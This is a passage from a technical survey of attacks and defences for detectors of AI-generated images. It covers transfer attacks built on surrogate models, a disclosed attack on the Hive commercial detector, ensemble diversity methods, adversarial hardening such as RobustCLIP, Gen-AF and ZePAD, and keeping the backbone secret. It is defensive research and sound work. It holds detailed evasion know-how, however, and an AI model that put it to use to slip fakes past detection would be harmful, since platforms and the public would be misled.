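Mavali and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on four detectors. UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP use CLIP backbones, DRCT-ConvB uses a ConvNeXt, and Corvi uses a ResNet-50. All four were trained on the same Stable Diffusion fakes. The table gives each detector's AUROC when the perturbation came from one of the others.

| Perturbation made on | UnivFD | DRCT-CLIP | DRCT-ConvB | Corvi |
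|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.4% | 87.7% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| UnivFD | – | 7.5% | 58.5% | 63.3% |
| DRCT-CLIP | 18.0% | – | 16.4% | 60.9% |
| DRCT-ConvB | 80.5% | 62.3% | – | 76.4% |
| Corvi | 77.5% | 63.6% | 0.7% | – |

The two CLIP detectors were very vulnerable to each other's perturbations. UnivFD's AUROC fell to 18.0% when the surrogate was DRCT-CLIP, but only to 80.5% when the surrogate was the ConvNeXt detector. The table also shows the same asymmetry that De Rosa and colleagues found. Convolutional detectors averaged an AUROC of 50% against perturbations from CLIP detectors, while CLIP detectors averaged 71% against perturbations from convolutional ones.

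Two results don't fit a simple division by backbone. DRCT-CLIP's perturbations reduced the ConvNeXt detector to 16.4%, while UnivFD's left it at 58.5%. DRCT-CLIP and the ConvNeXt detector both learned to tell photographs from a diffusion model's reconstructions of them, and this shared training method may have given them a common weakness despite their different backbones. Corvi's perturbations defeated the ConvNeXt detector almost completely, but the ConvNeXt detector's perturbations did little harm to Corvi. An operator who tested transfer in only one direction could badly misjudge this pair.

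Mavali and colleagues then computed perturbations to fool three detectors at once and tried them on the fourth. The strongest version, designed to survive changes such as resizing, drove all four detectors to an AUROC of about 0%. At a fixed threshold, none of them classified more than 3.1% of the perturbed images correctly. After simulated social media processing of ordinary severity, the average AUROC was still only 1.5%.

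The paper gives conflicting figures for a simpler version of the attack. Corvi's AUROC is 0.0% in the main results but averages about 50% in the breakdown by dataset. The figures for the strongest version are more consistent, since no detector averages more than about 6% in the breakdown.

Whichever detector was held out, one of the three surrogates had the same type of architecture, so this experiment doesn't test a type of backbone that the attacker has never tried. For instance, the perturbations used against UnivFD were made partly on DRCT-CLIP, and those used against Corvi were made partly on the ConvNeXt detector. A fairer test of diversity would attack UnivFD with several convolutional surrogates and no CLIP model. The single-surrogate results suggest that UnivFD would resist that attack better, but combining surrogates may improve transfer even when none of them shares the target's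 type of architecture.

The experiment shows that combining convolutional and CLIP backbones offers little protection against an attacker who has surrogates of both. Each perturbation had to fool both kinds of surrogate at once, and it still transferred to another detector. A platform that ran all four detectors and treated an item as fake if any one of them did would probably have missed most of these fakes, though Mavali and colleagues don't report a joint miss rate.

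Attacks that needed fewer resources did less damage. A single perturbation that an attacker can reuse on every image lowered UnivFD's AUROC to 28.6%, but ordinary social media processing raised it to 79.4%. An attack that used no surrogate and only submitted a limited number of altered images to the detector left its AUROC at 66.2%.

### The test on a commercial detector

Mavali and colleagues also tried the strongest attack on Hive, the commercial detector, using all four research detectors as surrogates. They tested 200 images through Hive's free web interface, which limited how many they could submit. Hive's AUROC fell from 98.9% to 76.6%. Hive's developers confirmed the results after the researchers disclosed them.

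An AUROC of 76.6% overstates how well a detector would perform in use. At a threshold where Hive wrongly flagged 5% of real images, it caught 99% of fakes before the attack and 30% after.

On one of the two sets of images, the attack reduced Hive's AUROC from 100% to 73.8%. On the other, a set of high-resolution images that had fooled people, it mainly caused false alarms. At the threshold Hive recommends, the detector still caught 82% of the perturbed fakes but correctly classified only 69.4% of the perturbed real images. With a perturbation half as strong, it caught fewer fakes (72%) but correctly classified more real images (82%). Mavali and colleagues suspect that Hive treated the stronger noise as a sign of AI generation, so an attacker who increased the strength could make fakes easier to catch.

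Hive's backbone is not public, so the test can't show whether the attack exploited a shared component. The attack hurt Hive even though its design is hidden, but Hive kept far more of its accuracy than the four research detectors did. This may be because its backbone differs from the surrogates', because its training data was better, or because it combines several checks.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

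A builder can train several models together and reward them for being different, instead of choosing different backbones and hoping their weaknesses differ. Research on this began with general image classifiers.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three ResNet-20 networks and averaged their outputs. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), lets the networks agree on the correct class but trains them to spread the remaining probability over different wrong classes. Given a photograph of a dog, one network might give the next highest probabilities to "car", "frog" and "ship", and another to "plane", "truck" and "cat". A perturbation that pushes the first network towards "frog" should have less effect on the second.

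On unperturbed CIFAR-10 photographs, the method made each network slightly worse but lowered the error rate of their averaged prediction from 6.8% to 6.6%. Under a standard white-box attack, the averaged prediction was 48.4% accurate, compared with 23.4% for three networks trained without the diversity reward.

Pang and colleagues' method can't work for a detector that only chooses between real and fake. It takes each network's probabilities for the wrong classes as a vector, scales the vector to length 1, and measures diversity by the squared volume that the networks' vectors span. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so every network's vector is the single number 1. Two or more identical vectors span no volume, so the measured diversity is zero however the networks are trained.

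The gains on ordinary classifiers also disappeared under stronger attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reduced the released networks' accuracy from 48.4% to 0% with perturbations of the same size. The original attacks had stopped before finding the strongest perturbations. One warning sign was that, at a larger perturbation size, the diverse networks had appeared more robust (30.4%) than a leading model trained directly on perturbed images (27.8%).

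The same evaluation broke two other defences that combine models. In the first, each network learned a different way to split the classes into two groups. The defence's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 57% to less than 5%. The second took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. That attack targeted the average of the three outputs rather than their vote, so changing the combination rule gave little protection. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already concluded that combining several weak defences doesn't produce a strong one when the attacker adapts to them.

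### Why different gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) explains mathematically why diversity alone can fail. Take two models, and let S be the highest cosine between the gradients of their losses on any input. Let β measure how quickly those gradients can change as the input changes, so that a smooth model has a small β. For a small enough perturbation of size ε, the probability that a successful attack on one model also pushes the other into the same wrong class is at most

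(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unperturbed inputs, ℓ measures how far inputs start from the attacker's chosen class, and B is the largest possible gradient length. Lowering S makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller, but a large β can cancel the benefit.

Suppose ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 3 and εB = 1. For two smooth models with βε² = 0.1, the bound is 11% if their gradients can point the same way (S = 1) and 8% if their gradients are always at least 90° apart (S = 0). For rougher models with βε² = 0.8, the bound is 20% even when S = 0. A gradient describes a model's behavior only near one input. In a rough model, the gradient changes direction within the range of changes the attacker can make, so two models that react differently to a small change may react alike to a larger one.

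The experiments in the paper agree with this. They compared ways of training several models on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under a white-box attack.

| Training method | Accuracy, smaller perturbation | Accuracy, perturbation twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse wrong answers (ADP) | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Dissimilar gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Diverse non-robust features (DVERGE) | 37.1% | 10.5% |
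| Dissimilar gradients and smoothness (TRS) | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Making the gradients dissimilar did nothing on its own. Adding smoothness raised accuracy to 50.5%, but doubling the perturbation removed most of that.

The third method, from *DVERGE* (2020), trains the models to rely on different non-robust features, the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues had described. Adding models helped, but not enough to make the set secure. In the paper's tests, going from three models to five raised accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% under the smaller perturbation and from 10.2% to 19.0% under the larger one.

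*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that networks trained with ADP, DVERGE or TRS resisted perturbations made on the other networks in their set, as intended, but that none was robust when attacked directly. The paper also tested sets in which a randomly chosen network classifies each input, which a platform might use to make its detector harder for attackers to predict. An attack designed for this arrangement consistently did more damage than a standard one, so standard tests overestimate the safety of random selection.

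These methods also require a builder to train all the models together. Most detector builders download pretrained backbones, so they could apply such methods only to the heads or during fine-tuning. If the backbones are frozen, training the heads can change which features the detectors use, but it can't make the backbones smoother.

### How much a different architecture still helps

The limited transfer that De Rosa and colleagues measured depended partly on the attacks available to them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many attacks the same way. They generated each attack's perturbations on a ResNet-50 and then tested them on other image classifiers, including four that use transformers, the architecture of the most common CLIP models.

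A basic attack fooled the four transformers between 7.5% and 15.7% of the time. One of the strongest newer attacks, using the same surrogate and the same limit on perturbation size, fooled them between 46.3% and 72.9% of the time. Architecture still mattered, since the newer attack fooled three other convolutional networks 82% to 85% of the time. But a platform that had measured its protection with the basic attack would have greatly overestimated that protection.

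These classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, and the perturbations could be twice as large as those Mavali and colleagues used, so the rates would probably be lower for two-class detectors. But attacks have improved, which is a reason to retest a mixed set regularly.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023) studied object detectors, which locate cars, people and other things in a picture. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, they combined two backbones, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, with three quite different sets of detection modules, which play the role of the head. They found that perturbations transferred more easily between systems with different modules than between systems with different backbones.

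Perturbations lowered precision modestly more when they came from a system with the same backbone as the target. One system with a ResNet-50 backbone had a precision score of 49.1 on unperturbed images. Its score fell to about 34 with perturbations from other ResNet-50 systems, and to between 35.3 and 35.9 with those from ConvNeXt systems. The gap was larger for a system with a ConvNeXt backbone. Its score fell from 55.4 to 36.3 with perturbations from another ConvNeXt system, and to between 41.0 and 42.6 with those from ResNet-50 systems.

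Li, Chen and Hu trained all these systems on perturbed images to make them more robust, which changes the weaknesses that remain. Ordinary detectors may therefore not show such small gaps. Musso and colleagues found much larger gaps between frozen backbones without such training.

A model trained for another task may add more diversity than another architecture does. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two of three object detectors with different backbones missed a bus in a photograph, and the third reported a person next to it who wasn't there. The three combined also missed the bus, but the combined system found it once a model trained to label every pixel was added. One photograph is weak evidence, but the idea fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that the pretraining task affects transfer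 more than the network's design does.

### What an extra backbone costs an attacker

Wu, Chow and colleagues also derive how the vulnerability of an averaged set depends on its size. Suppose N models are equally sensitive and every pair of their gradients has the same correlation ρ. Their result then says that the damage a perturbation of fixed length can do to the set, relative to a single model, is

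√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Each new model weakens the attack further if the models' gradients are uncorrelated, but the benefit levels off if they have any positive correlation ρ. The attack's relative strength then never falls below √ρ, however many models the platform adds. At ρ = 0.3 that limit is 0.55, so an attacker can compensate by making the perturbation at most 1.8 times as long.

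An attacker who has to divide one perturbation among several detectors can still fool them all if each is fragile enough. De Rosa and colleagues tested white-box attacks at two strengths, one twice the other, and the attacks succeeded every time at both. In the linear approximation, an attacker could divide the stronger perturbation among four uncorrelated detectors and still apply the weaker strength to each, because the strength against each falls by a factor of √4 = 2. Four such detectors might therefore all fail together, even if their weaknesses are entirely different. Adding backbones helps much more if each one is already hard to fool, as DINOv2 partly was in the tests by Musso and colleagues.

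Mixing backbones also makes the attack harder when the attacker doesn't know which ones the platform uses. Suppose the platform uses two of ten public backbones. An attacker who knows which two has to fool only those, but one who doesn't may try to fool all ten with the same perturbation. At ρ = 0.3, the table gives 0.81 for two models and 0.61 for ten, so the second attacker needs a perturbation about a third longer. With uncorrelated gradients, it would have to be more than twice as long. In practice the list of likely backbones is shorter than ten, since nearly all the strongest entries in the 2026 image contests used models from the DINO or CLIP families.

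A different backbone therefore protects a set best when the attacker has no similar model, perhaps because the backbone is private, its pretraining task is unusual, or the attacker hasn't thought to include it. The platform also has to flag an item when any one detector raises an alarm. Otherwise, the attacker can ignore the detector they can't fool. If every backbone is public and easy to disturb, adding another mainly means the attacker has to download one more surrogate and do more computing for each image.

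CLIP with DINO is the most important combination for current image detectors, but the evidence on it is incomplete. Perturbations made on CLIP seldom fooled the DINOv2 detector that Musso and colleagues built, so a platform that ran both detectors and flagged any image that either one caught would have stopped most of them. But each perturbation targeted only one backbone, and an attacker who knew about both would target them together. A platform needs to test its own detectors against such joint perturbations and count the fakes that get past all of them.

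## Hardening, changing or withholding the shared backbone

A developer can retrain the shared backbone to make it less sensitive to perturbations, whereas adding a second backbone leaves the first as fragile as before. A detector builder can alter their own copy until it no longer behaves like the public one, or a platform can hide which backbone it uses.

### How adversarial training hardens a backbone

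A *robust backbone* is one whose features move little when the input changes slightly. Developers usually produce one by adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed inputs. Starting from a public backbone f, they look for a new backbone g that makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the training images x:

max ‖g(x + δ) − f(x)‖², over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

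Training alternates between two steps. The first searches, for each image, for the small perturbation that pushes g's features furthest from the original ones. The second adjusts g's weights to shrink that distance. Neither step needs labels, so a developer can harden a backbone without knowing what others will build on it.

The formula includes the original features f(x) to rule out a backbone that gives every image the same features. Such a backbone would be perfectly stable, but no head could use it to classify anything.

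Successful hardening protects every linear head on the backbone. If no allowed perturbation moves the features by more than 0.5, a head whose weight vector has length 1 still catches every fake that scored more than 0.5 above its threshold. In practice, nobody knows exactly how far the features can move, because training only searches for the worst perturbation and may miss it. An attacker can also use larger perturbations than the developer trained for.

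This stability may be a particular drawback for detectors of generated images. Some of the traces that reveal a fake are small pixel patterns, so a backbone that is insensitive to small changes may miss some of them.

### RobustCLIP in an image detector

Mavali and colleagues tested this defence on UnivFD. They replaced its CLIP backbone with RobustCLIP, a public version of CLIP hardened by adversarial training, and trained a new linear head on the same images as before. They tried two versions. The attacker's perturbations were up to four times as large as those used to train the first version and up to twice as large as those used to train the second. The table gives AUROCs.

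| Attack | Ordinary CLIP | RobustCLIP, milder training | RobustCLIP, stronger training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| Projected gradient descent, a standard step-by-step search | 0.1% | 72.3% | 76.5% |
| Several surrogates at once | 0.0% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Several surrogates, designed to survive resizing | 0.1% | 60.5% | 72.2% |
| One perturbation for every image | 28.6% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
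| Queries to the detector, no surrogate | 66.2% | 76.5% | 78.2% |

The text of the paper gives somewhat higher figures for the attack designed to survive resizing, 68.9% and 75.7%. By either set of figures, the hardened detectors kept much of their ability to separate real from fake images, while the ordinary one lost all of it. Simulated social media processing then raised the hardened detectors' AUROCs under that attack to 75.7% and 77.2%, compared with 6.0% for the ordinary detector.

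Detectors with these AUROCs still miss many fakes. At a threshold that flags 5% of real images, the detector with the more strongly trained backbone caught 54.4% of fakes before the attack and 29.7% under the attack designed to survive resizing. The ordinary detector's share fell from 65.9% to zero.

Whether stronger hardening is worth its cost depends on how many images attackers perturb. At the detectors' default threshold, the milder version classified 82.7% of unperturbed images correctly and 56.9% of perturbed ones. The stronger version managed 77.7% and 65.9%. If a is the share of perturbed images, the two are equally accurate when

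82.7(1 − a) + 56.9a = 77.7(1 − a) + 65.9a

which gives a = 36%. Below that share, the milder version makes fewer mistakes. It was even slightly more accurate than ordinary CLIP on unperturbed images (82.7% against 80.9%), despite its lower AUROC.

The attacker probably did not have RobustCLIP. Mavali and colleagues don't name the surrogates for this test and say only that they used the same attacks as before. But for the attacks that used several surrogates, ordinary UnivFD's scores are identical to those in their main experiment, where the surrogates were the three other ordinary detectors.

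The surrogate used for projected gradient descent is less clear. The 0.1% for ordinary UnivFD is far below the 18.0% that the best single surrogate achieved earlier, so these perturbations may have come from UnivFD itself. They are unlikely to have come from the hardened detectors, because a white-box attack should do more damage than one transferred from other models. Projected gradient descent did less damage than the transferred attack, leaving AUROCs of 72.3% and 76.5% compared with 60.5% and 72.2%.

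The experiment therefore shows that RobustCLIP helps against attackers who prepared for ordinary CLIP. An attacker who downloaded RobustCLIP would probably do much more damage.

### Whether hardened backbones share a new weakness

If many builders switch to one robust backbone, it becomes the next shared component. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that even switching to different robust backbones may not avoid the problem, because models hardened in similar ways end up sensitive to the same parts of an image.

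To measure this, they built a sensitivity map for each model and image, with one entry for each colour value of each pixel. The entry is 0 if changing that value hardly affects the model's error, +1 if increasing it raises the error, and −1 if increasing it lowers the error. The similarity of two maps is the cosine between them. For instance, the maps (+1, 0, −1, 0, +1) and (+1, 0, −1, +1, 0) each have three non-zero entries and agree on two of them, so their cosine is 2/3.

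The maps of ordinary models were noisy and bore almost no resemblance to one another or to those of hardened models. Hardened models had maps that concentrated on the objects in the picture and were consistently similar, even between different network designs. Hardening seems to remove many of the fragile patterns that differ from model to model, leaving models dependent on the visible object, which is the same for all of them.

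Wang and colleagues then tested whether perturbations transfer. They took a system that answers questions about pictures and changed only its image encoder, using ordinary CLIP and three hardened versions: FARE (from the developers of RobustCLIP), TeCoA and SimCLIP. The table gives attack success rates, first for small perturbations and then for perturbations four times as large.

| Perturbation made on | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
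|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 35.0% / 39.6% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.6% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| FARE | 2.2% / 31.0% | 13.8% / 34.6% | 7.0% / 25.0% | 11.6% / 33.4% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% / 28.2% | 6.4% / 34.6% | 13.8% / 35.8% | 6.2% / 34.8% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% / 29.8% | 11.8% / 32.6% | 6.0% / 23.8% | 12.8% / 33.2% |

Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP almost never worked against the hardened encoders, but those made on one hardened encoder often worked against another. Small perturbations made on SimCLIP fooled the FARE system 11.8% of the time, nearly as often as those made on FARE itself (13.8%). The larger perturbations made on TeCoA worked as well against FARE as those made on FARE.

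The encoders all derive from CLIP, which could explain some of this similarity, but ordinary CLIP has the same origin and its perturbations didn't transfer. Wang and colleagues also found similar maps and some transfer among four hardened classifiers with different designs.

The classifier results are milder than the paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, suggests. Small perturbations transferred between hardened classifiers only 5.8% of the time on average, while white-box attacks on the same classifiers succeeded between 14% and 42% of the time. Wang and colleagues emphasise the ratio of these rates. For one pair, the rates were 13.6% and 42.0%, so transferred attacks succeeded about a third as often as white-box attacks. This ratio indicates how much of a model's remaining weakness other models share, but a platform also needs to know how often transferred attacks succeed.

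On that measure, hardening still helped. The best specialised transfer attack succeeded 14.3% of the time between ordinary classifiers and 5.9% of the time between hardened ones. But with perturbations four times as large, even a simple attack transferred between hardened classifiers 37.2% of the time.

Cleaning the input before it reaches the backbone had a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues tested eight cleaning methods, from simple blurring to diffusion models that add noise to an image and then restore it. An attacker who computed perturbations through one lightweight diffusion cleaner got past the eight methods 58% to 96% of the time. All the methods fed the same ordinary classifier, and the attacker had its weights, so the test resembled an attack by someone who knows a platform's backbone but not its preprocessing.

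None of these experiments used a detector of generated images. A head that detects traces of generation may rely on different features from a system that names objects, so hardened detectors could have more or fewer weaknesses in common than these systems did. Mavali and colleagues tested RobustCLIP against perturbations made on ordinary models, which the CLIP results suggest is one of the easiest cases for the defender. A harder test would use FARE, TeCoA or SimCLIP as the surrogate.

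### Fine-tuning a copy to resist the public model's perturbations

A builder can also change their own copy of the backbone. Ordinary full fine-tuning weakened the attacks of Pulfer and colleagues and of Arakelyan and colleagues, but other attacks still worked. Secure fine-tuning adds adversarial training to make the copy less sensitive to adversarial inputs, as well as different from the shared original.

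In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) first tested less demanding defences against two attacks on public backbones, including AdvEncoder, which several of them had developed. Adversarial training of the head alone left average attack success above 50%, because the attacker still had the exact backbone. They also tried nineteen ways of distorting the input before classification, such as blur, noise and compression. Even at the highest severity, AdvEncoder's success stayed above 40%, and the distortions made ordinary images harder to classify. Removing parts of the network reduced the attack's success only slightly, even when it lowered the classifier's accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points.

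Adversarial training of the whole model worked better but damaged the backbone's useful features. Their method, Gen-AF, tries to limit this damage in two stages. The first stage trains the backbone and head on perturbed images, but changes the backbone in much smaller steps than the head. It also penalises changes in the distances between images in feature space, so that two images of dogs that were close together before the perturbation stay close after it.

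In the second stage, Gen-AF measures how much each layer contributes to robustness by disturbing that layer's weights and checking how much worse the model does on perturbed images. It then uses ordinary images to retrain the 20% of layers that contribute least to robustness, and freezes the rest. This recovers some accuracy with little loss of robustness.

In one comparison, the standard classifier was right on 62.8% of unperturbed images. Gen-AF was right on 68.7% of unperturbed images and 62.3% under the AdvEncoder attack. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, scored 50.8% and 50.7% respectively. Gen-AF's effect on accuracy without an attack varied widely, however. With one backbone, it raised accuracy on animal photographs from 83.2% to 92.0% but lowered accuracy on images of everyday objects from 83.2% to 60.6%.

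Gen-AF also weakened backdoors planted in a backbone. A secret mark made a traffic-sign classifier give the attacker's chosen answer 98.6% of the time before the treatment and 3.2% afterwards. For a house-number classifier, the rate fell from 99.1% to 30.7%, so a builder can't assume that retraining removes every backdoor.

Gen-AF relies on small training steps, which also limit how far it can move a detector from the public model. When the researchers made the backbone's steps 100 times larger, accuracy after the first stage fell from 77.8% to 24.5%. A builder who wants weights very different from the public ones therefore needs enough data to relearn what the changes destroy.

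The main attacks on Gen-AF used the public backbone, not the hardened copy. A stronger attacker could harden the public backbone in the same way and use the result as a surrogate. Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that this surrogate might resemble the builder's copy more closely than the public backbone does. As with the earlier defences that combined several models, good results against existing attacks are weak evidence of robustness to stronger ones.

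### Combining hardened copies with a locally trained model

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes ZePAD, a newer method meant to regain the accuracy lost through adversarial training. ZePAD uses three backbones with separate heads. The builder hardens two public backbones and trains the third from scratch on their own unperturbed data.

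ZePAD gives more weight to whichever model is more confident. If a model's highest class probability is m, its vote has a weight proportional to

m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

A model with 90% confidence therefore gets 3.7 times the weight of one with 60% confidence. The method relies on the local model being confident on ordinary images and less confident on perturbed ones, where the hardened models outweigh it.

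The table compares the accuracy of these methods on the same task, using a backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Unperturbed images | Under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Gen-AF | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| ZePAD | 82.1% | 73.3% |

ZePAD also uses three models, while the other methods use one, and one of its models was trained specifically on the builder's data. In a test that removed one part at a time, using three backbones without adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 74.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from using several backbones.

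Lei and colleagues also tested an attacker who had both public backbones. They call this a white-box attack, although the attacker lacked the local model. ZePAD's average accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 89.1% across six datasets, compared with 13.7% to 41.5% for undefended classifiers. Results varied more for individual pairs of backbones, and one pair reached only 30.8% on a 20-class task. In another test, making the perturbations 60% larger lowered average accuracy from 79.5% to 57.8%.

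Confidence weighting could be risky for a detector with two classes. Suppose both hardened models assign a fake image an 80% probability of being fake, but a perturbation makes the local model assign it a 99% probability of being real. The local model then gets 52% of the total weight, and the combined probability that the image is fake is only 39%. A simple average would give 54%, and a majority vote would also flag the image. ZePAD is therefore safest if attackers can't obtain the local model or build a close substitute.

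The tests of Gen-AF and ZePAD mostly used ResNet-18 and small images of objects, animals, traffic signs or digits. Hardening the much larger backbones in current image detectors would take a lot of computation, because adversarial training has to search for new perturbations as the model changes. A builder would also have to check that the hardened copy still recognises fakes from unfamiliar generators.

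### What secrecy can add

Security engineers usually follow the principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, that a system should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A good key is hard to guess and easy to replace. The name of a public backbone makes a poor key because there are few plausible choices, and changing the backbone means retraining every head that uses it.

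Lei and colleagues argue that attackers can hardly tell which two backbones a ZePAD user has chosen, because so many are available. Their experiments cover 11 pretraining methods, which would give 55 possible pairs. Detector builders choose from a much narrower range. At least five of the 14 finalists in the 2026 deepfake contest started from CLIP ViT-L/14, so an attacker who always guessed that model would have been right for more than a third of the finalists.

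The results of Musso and colleagues give a rough idea of how much it helps to hide which backbone a detector uses. Suppose the detector is equally likely to use CLIP or DINOv2. An attacker who knows which one it uses succeeds 100% of the time against CLIP and 56% against DINOv2, or 78% on average. An attacker who doesn't know can make the perturbation using CLIP. That perturbation works against DINOv2 at most 10% of the time, so the attacker succeeds about 55% of the time overall. If the platform allows a second upload, the attacker can submit one version for each backbone and succeed at least 78% of the time. Secrecy therefore helps more when the platform also limits repeated uploads of nearly identical images.

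Some detectors reveal their backbone through their design. HERALD, for example, uses the chat model itself as its backbone, so anyone who knows which model a service runs also knows the backbone.

Keeping the weights private offers more protection than hiding the name of a public model, because an attacker can't guess millions of weights. But an attacker may not need the exact weights. Wang and colleagues warn that a public model hardened with the same kind of method can stand in for a private one. In their tests with small perturbations, an attacker using SimCLIP without access to FARE did nearly as much damage as an attacker with access. A private backbone trained by a well-known method on similar data could be vulnerable in the same way.

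Choosing a backbone at random for each input has the same limitation. Suppose a system switches between FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. With small perturbations, an attacker who always knew which encoder was in use would succeed 13.5% of the time on average, and one who prepared only for FARE would succeed 10.8% of the time. With the larger perturbations, not knowing the encoder would not reduce the attacker's success rate, which would be 35.1% for one who prepared only for TeCoA and 34.5% for one who always knew.

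A privately fine-tuned copy of a public backbone comes closest to a usable secret key, because the builder can replace it without training a new model at internet scale. If the copy has changed enough, an attacker who has only the public weights may do little damage. The builder can check this by computing adversarial perturbations on the public backbone and each earlier copy, then measuring how many still work on the new one. The copy has to stay on the platform's own servers, since anyone who receives the detector in an app may be able to extract its weights.

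Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to avoid buying two detectors that share a backbone. Vendors could tell customers and independent testers in confidence which backbone they use. The testers could then attack the detectors as if the backbone were public.
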